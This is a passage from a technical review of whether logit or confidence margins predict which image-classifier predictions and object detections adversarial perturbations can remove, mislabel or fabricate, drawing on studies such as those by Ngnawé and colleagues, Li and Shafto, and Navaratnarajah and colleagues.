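| CIFAR-10, 17 models | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0% to 97.9% | 13% to 33% |
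| CIFAR-100, 13 models | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4% to 98.0% | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10 under L2, 10 models | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95.6% to 99.0% | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 models | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91.0% to 96.3% | 25% to 36% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' model | 0.28 | 67.5% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu, Sun and colleagues' model | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83% |

A correlation of 0.85 means that the two margins rank about 92% of image pairs in the same order, and 0.68 means about 84%. These are strong results for a quantity that can be computed without an attack. They also held at other budgets, although below 2/255 and above 16/255 nearly all images fall on one side, so the comparison is less informative.

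False alarms are a more serious problem. For one CIFAR-10 model, trained with a widely used method called TRADES, the margin has an AUROC of 95.9% but a false-alarm rate of 25% when it catches 95% of the fragile images. The model labels about 53% of its test images correctly and keeps those labels under attack at 8/255. That is about 5,300 robust images, of which the margin would wrongly flag at least 1,300.

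The cutoff also has to be set separately for each model. The logit-margin cutoff that caught 95% of the fragile CIFAR-10 images was 1.2 for one model and 11.0 for another. To set it for a new classifier, someone would first have to attack a sample of its images.

That sample can be small. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images and chose the cutoff that best reproduced the robust accuracy on those 500. They then calculated the fraction of the 10,000 test images that the model classified correctly with a logit margin above the cutoff. That fraction came close to the robust accuracy that RobustBench reports, which is measured by running a battery of attacks on the full test set. For most models, the average error was already below 2 percentage points with 300 images. The estimate was poor for the two exceptions.

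They also checked whether the agreement holds within each class, using one strongly consistent CIFAR-10 model and one weakly consistent one. In the strongly consistent model, some classes were more fragile than others, and the logit margins reflected this. The correlation was also strong within every class. In the weakly consistent model, the correlation varied widely between classes. Detectors usually apply one threshold to all classes, so a similar check by class would matter there.

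The AUROC may be inflated because it includes misclassified images. The input margin is defined by the model's prediction, right or wrong, and the authors ran FAB on every test image. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that images a classifier gets wrong lie much closer to its decision boundary than images it gets right, under both ordinary and adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 models mislabel between 26% and 46% of the test images. If those images also have small logit margins, which seems likely, the cutoff can easily flag them as fragile, and the AUROC among correct predictions alone could be lower. That AUROC would be the relevant one for detectors, because suppression concerns correct detections.

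### The two exceptions

The weak models come from Ding and colleagues (2020) and from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), who did not write the pedestrian study by Xu and colleagues. Ngnawé and colleagues credit the first model to a different group in their main results table, but to Ding and colleagues in their text and in their follow-up experiment on that model.

In Ding and colleagues' model, the logit margin is a poor guide overall, agreeing with the input margin on only 64% of pairs. In the other model, an AUROC of 83% suggests a moderately useful ranking, but the false-alarm rate is just as bad as in the first. About one fragile image in twenty has a larger logit margin than 83% of the robust images, so a cutoff that misses only 5% of the fragile images also flags about 83% of the robust ones.

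One possible cause of the mismatch is that the logit margin ignores the distances between the classes' weight vectors, which affect the exact distance to the decision boundary in feature space. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the exact distance instead, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.32 for Ding and colleagues' model and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other, and changed by no more than 0.03 for the rest of the models they compared. The mismatch must therefore arise mostly in the layers before the last.

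The features those layers produce still contain much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to read an image's features and predict its input margin, and they call the prediction a pseudo-margin. The extra network has five layers of 512 units and learned from 5,000 training images whose input margins an attack had already estimated, with 1,000 of these held back for validation. On the test set the results were:

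| Model | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues | logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues | pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33% |

The pseudo-margin brings the second model up to about the level of the weakest of the other 17 CIFAR-10 models, while the first stays well below it. The method requires attacking several thousand images in advance, but then takes almost no computation for each new image. In principle, someone could train the same kind of network on the features of a detector's candidate boxes, although the training data would need an estimated distance for each box.

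### Training classifiers on their margins

Both exceptions came from attempts to enlarge the input margin, which may not be a coincidence. Researchers had trained networks to increase margins for years before anyone proposed using margins to flag fragile images. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes an early method that turned the first-order estimate of the margin into a loss, so that training pushed images away from the boundary at any chosen layer of the network. Later methods became more complicated, and the paper re-evaluates the one by Xu, Sun and colleagues because it is unclear which of its parts produce the robustness.

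Training for a larger input margin seems to have worked as a defence. Xu, Sun and colleagues' model correctly classifies 63.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack at 8/255, the third-best figure among the 19 models. But its logit margins rank images by fragility worse than those of all but one model. Two models are too few to establish that margin maximisation causes the poor ranking, and the L2 results are weak evidence against that explanation. A model that appears to come from Ding and colleagues' work has the lowest correlation of the ten L2 models, but that correlation is still 0.66, and the model's AUROC is 95.9%.

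A second line of work keeps the loss the same but gives extra weight to the training images that seem closest to the boundary, using an approximation of the input margin. The logit margin is the approximation that takes the least compute. According to Asante and colleagues, its use for choosing which images to perturb comes from a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues. Their version subtracts the largest logit among the wrong classes from the logit of the true class, so it is negative when the model is wrong, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues' margin is never negative.

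Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, apply the idea to a classifier that sorts microscope slides of lung tumours into subtypes, using 203,226 image patches from 143 slides. During training, slides with small logit margins get more weight, and the weight rises smoothly as the margin falls below a set level. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training slides and 0.64 on validation slides and present these as evidence of margin consistency.

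Those figures look like Ngnawé and colleagues' but don't replicate their result, because the figures compare the logit margin with the distance to the boundary in feature space. That distance is a logit gap divided by a constant for each pair of classes, so some agreement follows from the algebra. Testing whether the margin predicts fragility would require correlating it with the distance in pixels, which would mean attacking the slides.

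*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds a penalty for small margins and a second penalty for predictions that change when noise or blur is added to the image. On CIFAR-100, its ResNet-50 had margins 58% larger than the baseline's, while the overall size of its logits rose by only 5%, so most of the gain came from better separation between classes and not from scaling up the logits. The paper measures robustness on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and one network's accuracy on these rose from 24.8% to 31.3%. Corruptions are not chosen to fool the model, so this result is weak evidence about the smallest harmful perturbation.

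### Why the two orders might agree

The hypothesis from Ngnawé and colleagues, that the layers before the last stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, leads to margin consistency in a few steps. Let h be the part of the network that turns an image into features, and let x′ be the closest point to x on the decision boundary. Suppose that h preserves distances up to a factor κ, at least in directions that lead towards the boundary:

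‖x − x′‖ = κ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Such a map sends the nearest boundary point in pixel space to the nearest boundary point in feature space. The right-hand side is then κ times the distance from the image's features to the boundary. If the classes' weight vectors are all about equally far apart, that distance is proportional to the logit margin. The input margin is then also proportional to the logit margin, so ranking images by either margin gives the same order.

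The hypothesis is stronger than consistency requires. A constant factor makes margins proportional to distances, but consistency requires only that larger distances go with larger margins. The factor κ must also be nearly the same for different images. If each image had its own κ, the argument would have the problem of unequal slopes.

The explanation is plausible because, in robust classifiers, pixel distance correlates with feature distance, and feature distance correlates with logit margin. The paper doesn't test it against alternatives, such as a stretch factor that varies in step with the margin.

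The correlation depends on how the images rank by distance from the boundary, not on how large the distances are. This is why, among the 32 models, its strength has no clear relation to robust accuracy, the share of images that are correctly labelled and farther than 8/255 from the boundary. A CIFAR-100 model with a robust accuracy of only 19% has a correlation of 0.83, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 68%, has 0.73. If training doubled every image's distance from the boundary, robust accuracy would rise but the order of the images would stay the same. The margin can therefore be a poor guide to which images are fragile even in a robust classifier, as it is in Xu, Sun and colleagues' model.

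### Classifiers without adversarial training

All the models with high correlations had learned to resist perturbations. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary classifiers because nearly every image is fragile in them, and Sabouri Rad and colleagues doubt input margins in these classifiers for the same reason. If an attack at 8/255 changes the prediction on every image, a cutoff that flags every image as fragile is correct.

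One could still rank the images by input margin, but the difference between 0.3/255 and 0.6/255 has little practical meaning when both are smaller than one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file. Both changes are invisible, so a user can't learn from the ranking which prediction to trust.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* reports that the decision boundary moves closer to natural images during ordinary training, until it lies near most of them. Adversarial training can prevent this.

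In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 undefended image networks, each with a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes on top, using 994 test images. They had to shrink the per-pixel budget to 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the 8/255 in the CIFAR tests, to leave enough surviving images for a comparison. Most of their results use an L2 budget of 0.25, which is about 0.16/255 per value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image.

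They also measure how well the margin and the slope together account for the outcome. They divide each image's logit margin by the largest drop that the straight-line estimate predicts within the budget. The result, which they call the margin slack λ, is the estimated distance to the boundary divided by the budget. A slack of 2 means that, by this estimate, the image could withstand a perturbation twice as large as the budget allows.

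Two further quantities, in the same units, record how the real attack departs from the straight line. The shortfall κ (unrelated to the stretch factor above) is the part of the predicted drop that a single gradient step fails to deliver. The drift ρ is the extra drop that many small steps achieve beyond the single one. What remains of the margin after the attack is

λ + κ − 1 − ρ

and the image keeps its label if this is positive. For example, with λ = 2, κ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, the remainder is 1.2 and the image survives. If a longer attack raises ρ to 1.7, the remainder is −0.1 and the image falls, although its margin and slope on the clean image are the same as before.

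The median drift of a network's images after 10 attack steps was a good predictor of how much accuracy the network lost when the attack ran for 200 steps instead of 10 with the same budget (a Spearman correlation of 0.81). The images' median slack had no relation to this loss (−0.02). ViT-B/16 classified 60.1% of images correctly under the 10-step attack and only 8.4% under the 200-step attack, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

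That comparison is between networks, so it doesn't show whether the margin ranks images within a single network. Other data from Huang and colleagues come closer. In the network DeiT3 ViT-B/16, they picked out images with slack between 1 and 4 for which the 10-step attack had removed about as much margin as the straight line predicted. Of the 12 images with little shortfall and little drift, 11 survived 200 steps, compared with 6 of the 18 with a lot of both. The groups are tiny, but the pattern was the same in narrower bands of slack. For these images, much of the outcome couldn't be predicted from the clean margin and the slope, and the difference showed up only under attack.

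The straight-line estimate usually overstated how much margin a single step would remove. The step removed more than predicted in only 7% of the 39,172 pairs of image and network. The outputs changed more slowly than their initial slopes implied, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had found on a much smaller network. Repeated steps made up the shortfall by turning away from the initial gradient, and they made up far more of it on some images than on others.

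Adversarial training removes most of this problem, at least at such small budgets. Huang and colleagues compared four robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust networks lost no images when the attack went from 10 steps to 200, and their median slack was higher by 4 to 39. With that much slack, moderate differences in drift can't determine the outcome.

Neural collapse may partly explain why the two kinds of network differ. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards a single point as training continues long after the classifier gets every training image right. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that this could destroy margin consistency, because an image's position within its class encodes its distance from the boundary. Huang and colleagues have indirect evidence for this. Across 40 of their networks, those with more tightly clustered classes tended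 to have larger shortfall and larger drift, with correlations of about 0.5 in size. Neither team has tested whether collapse lowers the correlation between logit margin and input margin.

Adversarial training also changes which images look safe. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) ranked all the frog photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set by confidence, once with an ordinary network and once with an adversarially trained one, and the two rankings differed widely. For instance, the adversarially trained networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. The rankings could both be right, since the two networks also have different boundaries, but a list of fragile images from a robust classifier can't be carried over to an undefended one.

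The same paper predicts, from a simplified, exactly solvable model, that adversarial perturbations lower the logits most on the training images where the network is most confident. If this held more widely, the logits would also change fastest around the most confident images, and a large margin would protect them less than it seems to.

Margin predicts fragility better under milder perturbations. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports 84 runs of convolutional and transformer classifiers on perturbed copies of clean images, with no attacker choosing the perturbations. How far an image's logits moved was almost unrelated to its margin (Spearman correlation −0.02 for the convolutional networks), so the images that changed label were mostly those with small margins. But an attacker looks for the direction in which the logits move fastest,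 and their average movement under ordinary perturbations may not show how fast that is.

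## Are low-confidence detections easier to suppress?

Low-confidence detections were easier to suppress in the most direct test available, but the effect was weak. Li and Shafto attacked five detectors and found that detections with lower clean confidence disappeared more often on every one. Confidence made less difference to suppression than to the other two attacks they tried. Their attack perturbed a different object in the same photograph, not the target itself.

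The more obvious experiment would perturb the objects themselves, group them by clean confidence and compare how often the detections in each group disappear. No study of that kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest work perturbs the pixels a detection depends on, but reports success rates only for all confidence levels combined.

### Hiding one object by changing another

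Li and Shafto asked whether an attacker could conceal the purpose of an attack. In their example, someone puts a sticker on a bench, a self-driving car misses the stop sign nearby, and the attacker claims the sticker is art. The experiment imitates this with photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object categories.

They ran each detector on the clean images and kept only the objects it had found correctly, with a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.3 with the annotated box. From these they picked one object at random as the target and another, not overlapping it, to perturb, and they skipped images without such a pair. Since every target was a correct detection, errors on clean images can't inflate the result, as they may have done in the classifier tests.

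The five detectors were YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that refines its boxes over several stages. All had standard pretrained weights. Each faced three gradient attacks:

- The suppression attack deletes the target from the list of correct answers and then changes the pixels to lower the detector's loss on the edited list.
- The mislabelling attack gives the target a random other class in the list and lowers the loss in the same way.
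- The untargeted attack raises the loss on the original list, so it disturbs every object in the image at once.

The untargeted attack experiment measured only what happened to the chosen target. In one example, the attack made Faster R-CNN miss a kite and report bananas that weren't there, but the experiment didn't count such false detections.

Each attack ran for up to 200 steps on samples of 4,000 images. The step size was just large enough for all the steps together to take a pixel from black to white, which at 200 steps is 0.005 per step, or about 1.3/255. The same two cut-offs of 0.3, applied to the attacked image, determined success, so a target can also be lost because its box has shifted.

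The regressions on confidence use only the 200-step runs without a cap, not the repeat with a cap of 0.05. The coefficients therefore describe an attacker who is allowed to repaint the other object completely, rather than one limited to a small perturbation.

### Fifteen combinations, one direction

Lower target confidence was associated with higher attack success in all 15 combinations of detector and attack, and every coefficient was statistically significant. The table gives each coefficient, followed in brackets by the factor by which the odds of success rise when the target's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

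| Detector | Suppression | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | −0.77 (1.5) | −2.23 (3.0) | −3.91 (7.1) |
| SSD | −1.06 (1.7) | −1.62 (2.2) | −2.33 (3.2) |
| RetinaNet | −3.06 (4.6) | −6.13 (21) | −6.05 (21) |
| Faster R-CNN | −2.08 (2.8) | −3.90 (7.0) | −3.72 (6.4) |
| Cascade R-CNN | −1.30 (1.9) | −2.43 (3.4) | −3.18 (4.9) |

The regression would give the same slopes if it used the score margin instead of the confidence, because the margin is the confidence minus the threshold, which was 0.3 for every target. The regression assumes that equal steps in confidence have equal effects. Li and Shafto didn't try the logit scale, which the first-order estimate suggests would fit better.

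They also sorted the targets by confidence into groups of equal size and plotted success against confidence, with the fitted curve drawn over the group averages. The paper shows success rates for separate bands of clean confidence only in this plot.

How much these odds matter depends on how often the attacks succeed at all. The regression tables don't list success rates, but their coefficients and standard errors determine them approximately:

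| Detector | Suppression | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| SSD | 32% | 21% | 22% |
| RetinaNet | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7% | 3% | 6% |

Confidence had its largest effect on mislabelling in RetinaNet, but that attack worked on only about 95 of 4,000 targets. If it succeeds on 0.5% of targets with a confidence of 0.9, it succeeds on about 10% of those with a confidence of 0.4. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 12 to 40 for the factor of 21. For suppression on YOLOv3, the interval is 1.3 to 1.7. If 30% of the targets at 0.9 disappear, about 39% of those at 0.4 do.

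For each sample, Li and Shafto drew 20 batches of 200 images from a set of 5,000. Images could repeat between batches but not within one, so each sample of 4,000 probably holds fewer than 2,800 different images. This makes the intervals somewhat too narrow, but the trend still holds, because even the weakest of the 15 coefficients is 4.7 standard errors from zero.

Even so, confidence predicts poorly which detections will fail. The test statistic of a coefficient, together with the success rate, gives the approximate gap in average confidence between the suppressed targets and the surviving ones, relative to the spread of confidences. The gap is about 0.17 standard deviations on YOLOv3 and 0.55 on RetinaNet. If the confidences in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the AUROC for suppression would be:

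- YOLOv3: 0.55
- SSD: 0.57
- Cascade R-CNN: 0.58
- Faster R-CNN: 0.64
- RetinaNet: 0.65

These figures are rough because real confidences are not normally distributed. They are not far above chance, and on YOLOv3, knowing the scores of two detections would barely help a user guess which one the attack would remove.

Ngnawé and colleagues found AUROCs above 90% for most of their robust classifiers. The gap between the two results doesn't prove that margins are less informative in detectors, because the experiments differ. Their attack could change every pixel, and they defined fragility by distance to the decision boundary. Here the attacker can change only another part of the image, and the attack either succeeds or fails.

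### Why confidence matters least for suppression

On all five detectors, the coefficient for suppression is smaller in absolute value than the coefficients for the other two attacks. Li and Shafto don't discuss this difference, but the study's design may explain it.

One possible explanation is that the attack had no cap on the size of the perturbation. If the attacker can change the other object's pixels freely, the outcome may depend mostly on whether that object can influence the target's score, and less on how far the score has to fall. The paper's other results fit this explanation. In a later experiment, Li and Shafto placed a square next to a random target and perturbed the square instead of an object. In their regression for suppression, when a square spans 30% of the image, increasing its distance from the target from 1% to 20% of the image's width divides the odds of success by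 nearly 8 on YOLOv3 and by more than 100 on RetinaNet. Raising the target's confidence from 0.4 to 0.9 divides the odds by 1.5 and 4.6, respectively. With large squares close to the target, suppression succeeded nearly every time on YOLOv3 and SSD, so confidence could make little difference there.

The untargeted attack doesn't aim at the target, so any drop in the target's score is a side effect of damage to everything in the image. This resembles the classifier runs with perturbations that no attacker had chosen, where the images that changed label were mostly those with small margins. A detection that the attack affects only incidentally will probably survive unless its score was already near the threshold.

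YOLOv3 has a further complication. Its suppression attack lowers only the objectness score, which is one of the two factors in the confidence. Two detections can then have the same confidence and very different distances to cover:

| Objectness × class = confidence | Objectness at which confidence reaches 0.3 | Fall needed in the objectness logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × 0.53 = 0.50 | 0.57 | 2.7 |
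| 0.53 × 0.95 = 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.9 |

The attack has to lower the first detection's objectness about three times as far. Confidence is therefore an imprecise measure of how far the attack has to lower objectness, which may be why YOLOv3 has the smallest suppression coefficient of the five. This explanation applies only to YOLOv3, because the suppression attack on SSD and RetinaNet lowers the loss on the class scores themselves.

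### Classes the detector finds easy or hard

Confidence might stand in for something else, such as how well the detector knows the class. Li and Shafto tested this by adding the detector's average accuracy on the target's class to the regression, along with an interaction term. With the interaction, the slope for confidence is no longer a single number:

slope = b + d × (class accuracy)

Here b is the coefficient of confidence and d is the coefficient of the interaction. For suppression on SSD, b is 0.02 and d is −1.91, so the slope is almost zero for a class the detector nearly always gets wrong and becomes more negative as accuracy rises. For suppression on Faster R-CNN, b is −6.55 and d is 6.51, so the slope is steepest for a class the detector nearly always gets wrong and approaches zero as accuracy rises.

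The next table converts these slopes, as before, into the factor by which the odds rise when confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Judging by the coefficients, the average target belonged to a class with an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.8, so the two columns represent a hard class and a fairly easy one.

| Detector and attack | Class accuracy 0.4 | Class accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, suppression | 1.5 | 2.1 |
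| SSD, mislabelling | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| SSD, untargeted | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, suppression | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, mislabelling | 33 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, untargeted | 12 | 5.4 |

YOLOv3 behaves like SSD under all three attacks, and so does RetinaNet under the untargeted one. The remaining interactions, including all three on Cascade R-CNN, are not significant. Lower confidence still goes with higher odds in every cell of the table, so class accuracy alone doesn't explain the trend. But how much a given score margin protects a detection depends on its class, and whether easy or hard classes benefit more depends on the detector. A single cut-off on the margin would therefore flag fragile detections more reliably in some classes than in others.

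Li and Shafto call the effect of class accuracy mixed and warn that the interactions make it hard to interpret. They report in the text that higher accuracy lowers success in five combinations and raises it in four, but their table shows only three significant decreases. Neither count means much, because with an interaction in the model, the coefficient of accuracy gives its effect for a target with zero confidence, and the experiment had no targets below 0.3.

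### Does a likelier wrong class make mislabelling easier?

Li and Shafto found no consistent evidence that mislabelling is easier when the detector already gives the attacker's chosen class a fair probability on the clean image. They had expected this effect, which would follow if rival classes mattered in detectors as they do in classifiers. After they accounted for the target's confidence, the coefficient on the chosen class's probability was not significant for SSD, Faster R-CNN or Cascade R-CNN, positive for RetinaNet and negative for YOLOv3.

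The negative result on YOLOv3 is less surprising than it looks, because this regression lets the effect of the intended class's probability vary with the target's confidence. A tenfold higher probability for the intended class multiplies the attack's odds of success by about 1.3 at a target confidence of 0.9, but by about 0.9 at a confidence of 0.4. The effect changes from negative to positive near a confidence of 0.56.

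The test was also weak because the attacker chose the target class at random from the 79 others, so in most cases it was presumably ranked well below second. Testing whether a narrow gap between a detection's top two classes makes mislabelling easier would require an attack that targets the second-ranked class.

### Choosing targets below 0.5

An attacker doesn't have to take a random target. In a follow-up experiment, Li and Shafto chose objects on purpose, using three conditions that had each raised success before:

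- The target's confidence is below 0.5.
- The perturbed object covers more than 25% of the image.
- The two objects are less than 25% of the image apart.

The experiment covered all eight combinations of the three conditions being met or unmet, with 200 images per combination and 200 steps per attack. Every attack succeeded more often on every detector as more conditions were met. When all three held, suppression and mislabelling succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. The untargeted attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on the other three detectors.

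These are the paper's most striking success rates, but they don't isolate the effect of low confidence, because each also depends on a large perturbed object close to the target. The regression uses only the number of conditions met, so it treats the three as interchangeable. Its result would be much the same if only size and distance affected success. Li and Shafto conclude that the factors raise success independently, but a count of conditions can't establish that.

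The design includes the right comparison, between targets with confidence below 0.5 and the others when the other two conditions are the same. The paper doesn't report this as a separate test, but its code, datasets and perturbed images are public, so others could run it.

### What else could produce the trend

Li and Shafto describe their experiment as randomized because they chose the targets and perturbed objects at random, but they couldn't randomly assign the targets' confidence. Low-confidence objects also differ from high-confidence ones in other ways, and any of those differences could make them easier to hide.

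Target size is the most obvious possible confounder. Small and distant objects often score lower, and because a detector has fewer pixels of evidence for them, a disturbance elsewhere in the image may affect them more. The regression on confidence has no other predictor, so it does not control for target size. A separate regression includes the size of the perturbed object and its distance from the target, but not the size of the target.

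Occlusion is another candidate, since detectors might give partly hidden objects lower confidence and also rely more on their surroundings. But some evidence suggests that confidence doesn't always fall with occlusion. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt, on 720 simulated scenes with clutter in front of the target object. As the share of scenes with the object visible fell from 52% to 16%, average confidence rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51.

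Grounding DINO's scores depended far more on the kind of object than on how much of it was visible. A package of cream cheese scored 0.60 although it was hidden from the camera in all of its scenes, while a ketchup bottle visible in 88% of its scenes scored 0.39. If the older detectors behave similarly, the kind of object would be a more serious confounder than occlusion. But Grounding DINO works differently from all five of them, and nobody has attacked it in these scenes.

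The choice of detectors also limits the result. Four of the five date from 2015 to 2017 and YOLOv3 from 2018, and none is a transformer. The cut-off of 0.3 also excludes a large group of detections. Many systems report boxes with lower scores, and at a threshold of 0.1, the boxes between 0.1 and 0.3 would have the narrowest margins.

The most important limit is that the attack was indirect, changing only the pixels of another object. In the first-order estimate, such an attack relies on the target's gradient over those pixels, which is a small part of the whole gradient. The ranking of detections by the size of this partial gradient may not match their ranking under an attack on the target itself. If low-confidence detections rely more on their surroundings, an indirect attack will remove them more often for that reason, even if their margins have no effect.

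### Evidence from outside the box

Work on explaining detections suggests that low-confidence detections rely more on their surroundings. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) attacked the pixels that cause a detection. Their tool, BlackCAtt, finds these causal pixels without access to the inside of the detector. For each detection, it looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the same detection when a neutral value replaces the rest of the image.

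The method was applied to three detectors with different designs (YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and the transformer RT-DETR), using COCO images in which the detector reported exactly one object. The causal pixels lay partly or wholly outside the box in 62% of cases for YOLOv11 and 63% for RT-DETR. The figure for Faster R-CNN is 75%, but the breakdown behind it adds up to about 106%, so it is less reliable.

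The supplement sorts these results by confidence. From its percentages, one can work out how often all the causal pixels lay inside the box in each band:

| Clean confidence | YOLOv11 detections | All causal pixels inside | RT-DETR detections | All causal pixels inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 564 | 13% | 52 | 13% |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 409 | 27% | 24 | 13% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 553 | 30% | 29 | 28% |
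| 0.70 to 0.85 | 1,249 | 40% | 73 | 26% |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 2,662 | 45% | 2,539 | 38% |

For YOLOv11 detections with scores below 0.29, about half of the causal pixels were inside the box on average, compared with 94% for detections above 0.91. The share of causal pixels inside the box correlates modestly with confidence (Spearman correlation of 0.30 for YOLOv11 and 0.27 for RT-DETR), and the RT-DETR confidence bands below 0.85 contain few detections. Box size may explain part of the pattern, because a small box has less room for causal pixels.

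An attacker who can change only pixels outside the box has more influence over a low-confidence detection than a high-confidence one. Li and Shafto tested this kind of attack and found that low-confidence targets were easier to attack, which may be partly because those detections depend more on context. If so, a direct attack would show a weaker link with confidence than they found. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies, and it could be wrong, since a direct attack may depend on the margin in ways that an indirect one can't.

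### Attacks on the causal pixels

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also disturbed the causal pixels, starting with simple one-step changes such as blurring them, adding noise or shifting them slightly. On YOLOv11, these changes removed 7.8% of detections when applied to causal pixels inside the box and 3.3% when applied to those outside. The successful outside changes covered less than a third of the area. RT-DETR lost about 0.1% of its detections in either case. Blurring the inside pixels removed 1,241 detections from YOLOv11 and 17 from RT-DETR.

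RT-DETR is also more confident than YOLOv11. It scored 84% of its detections above 0.91, compared with 24% for YOLOv11. This doesn't establish that larger margins explain RT-DETR's resistance, because scores from different detectors aren't on a common scale and the two detectors differ in many other ways.

The full BlackCAtt attack adds noise to the causal pixels outside the box, then to those inside, then to all of them, and finally shrinks any successful perturbation to make it less visible. Its three variants removed 25% to 33% of YOLOv11's detections within fixed limits on distortion, and relabelled 15% to 23%. Noise spread over the whole image removed less than 1%. Removal was much harder in images with several detections. A later version of the attack succeeded on about 4% of them under a limit on the L2 norm, and on 16% when it could make strong changes to only 0.5% of the pixels.

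Navaratnarajah and colleagues state that removing, relabelling and adding detections each work better at different ranges of confidence, and they refer to the supplement for details. But the supplement doesn't give success rates by confidence for any of these goals. It only breaks down the positions of the causal pixels by confidence and plots distortion against confidence. The plot shows that the L2 size of the perturbation generally increases with the detection's confidence, for all three detectors and all attack methods. Navaratnarajah and colleagues take this to mean that confident detections require more effort.

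This is the closest the evidence on detectors comes to measuring an input margin under direct attack, and its direction agrees with the theory. One problem is that the plot includes only successful attacks, so the detections that resisted are missing. If those were mostly confident ones, distortion rises more steeply with confidence than the plot shows, so the evidence may be stronger than it looks.

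Object size could bias the result in the opposite direction. The L2 size of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels changed, and a large object probably has more causal pixels to change. If large objects also score higher, distortion would increase with confidence even if the margin had no influence. The paper doesn't separate the effects of object size and margin. The distances are also loose upper bounds, because the attack only adds noise and doesn't use gradients.

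The plot can't add much for Faster R-CNN, because 554 of the 561 detections that the supplement sorts by confidence scored above 0.91. When scores are this close together, only a logit scale could spread the detections out enough to compare them.

### The missing direct test

Most suppression studies can't show whether low-confidence detections are easier to suppress because of how they choose their targets or report their results. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) attacks pedestrian detection in infrared images, but, following earlier infrared studies, it tests only the roughly 120 pedestrians on which the detector was most confident. This choice makes sense for comparing attacks, since every missed detection can then be attributed to the attack, but it excludes low-confidence detections.

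Other studies vary the confidence threshold without sorting detections by their clean-image scores. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) perturbs pixels inside the objects' boxes and compares thresholds of 0.25 and 0.50 on example images. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that patch attacks succeed more often as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold narrows every detection's margin at once, so these comparisons don't show whether the detections that fail are the ones that had the lowest scores on the clean image.

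Xu and colleagues' pedestrian study perturbs images directly and uses the margin on the clean image, but it reports one step count per image and no success rates by confidence band.

A direct test would also need a much smaller perturbation budget than the 0.031 that Chow and colleagues used, because a budget that large would suppress high-confidence detections along with low-confidence ones.

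## Are boxes just below the threshold easier to turn into false detections?

In theory they are, but there is even less direct evidence for this than for suppression. Several attacks create many false detections with small perturbations. The papers describing these attacks count the false boxes but don't report their scores on the clean image, so the results can't show whether the boxes that crossed the threshold t had started closest to it.

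The prediction uses the same first-order estimate, except that the attacker raises a background candidate's logit to the threshold instead of lowering a detection's. The table uses a threshold of 0.25, a cap on the change to each pixel value, and the invented slope of 200 from the earlier example.

| Clean score | Rise needed in logits | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.4/255 |
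| 0.05 | 1.85 | 2.4/255 |
| 0.01 | 3.50 | 4.5/255 |
| 0.001 | 5.81 | 7.4/255 |

At the same slope, removing a detection that scores 0.9 took a perturbation of 4.2/255. A candidate scoring 0.01 is therefore about as far from the threshold in logits as that detection is. Candidates scoring 0.01 and 0.001 look almost equally far from the threshold on the confidence scale, but in logits the second is about 66% farther away.

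### One candidate or all of them

An object disappears only when no candidate that matches it is left above t, so the farthest of its candidates limits the attacker. A false detection needs a single background candidate above t, so the nearest one does:

suppression distance ≥ largest mᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ among the candidates on the object

fabrication distance ≈ smallest mᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ among the background candidates

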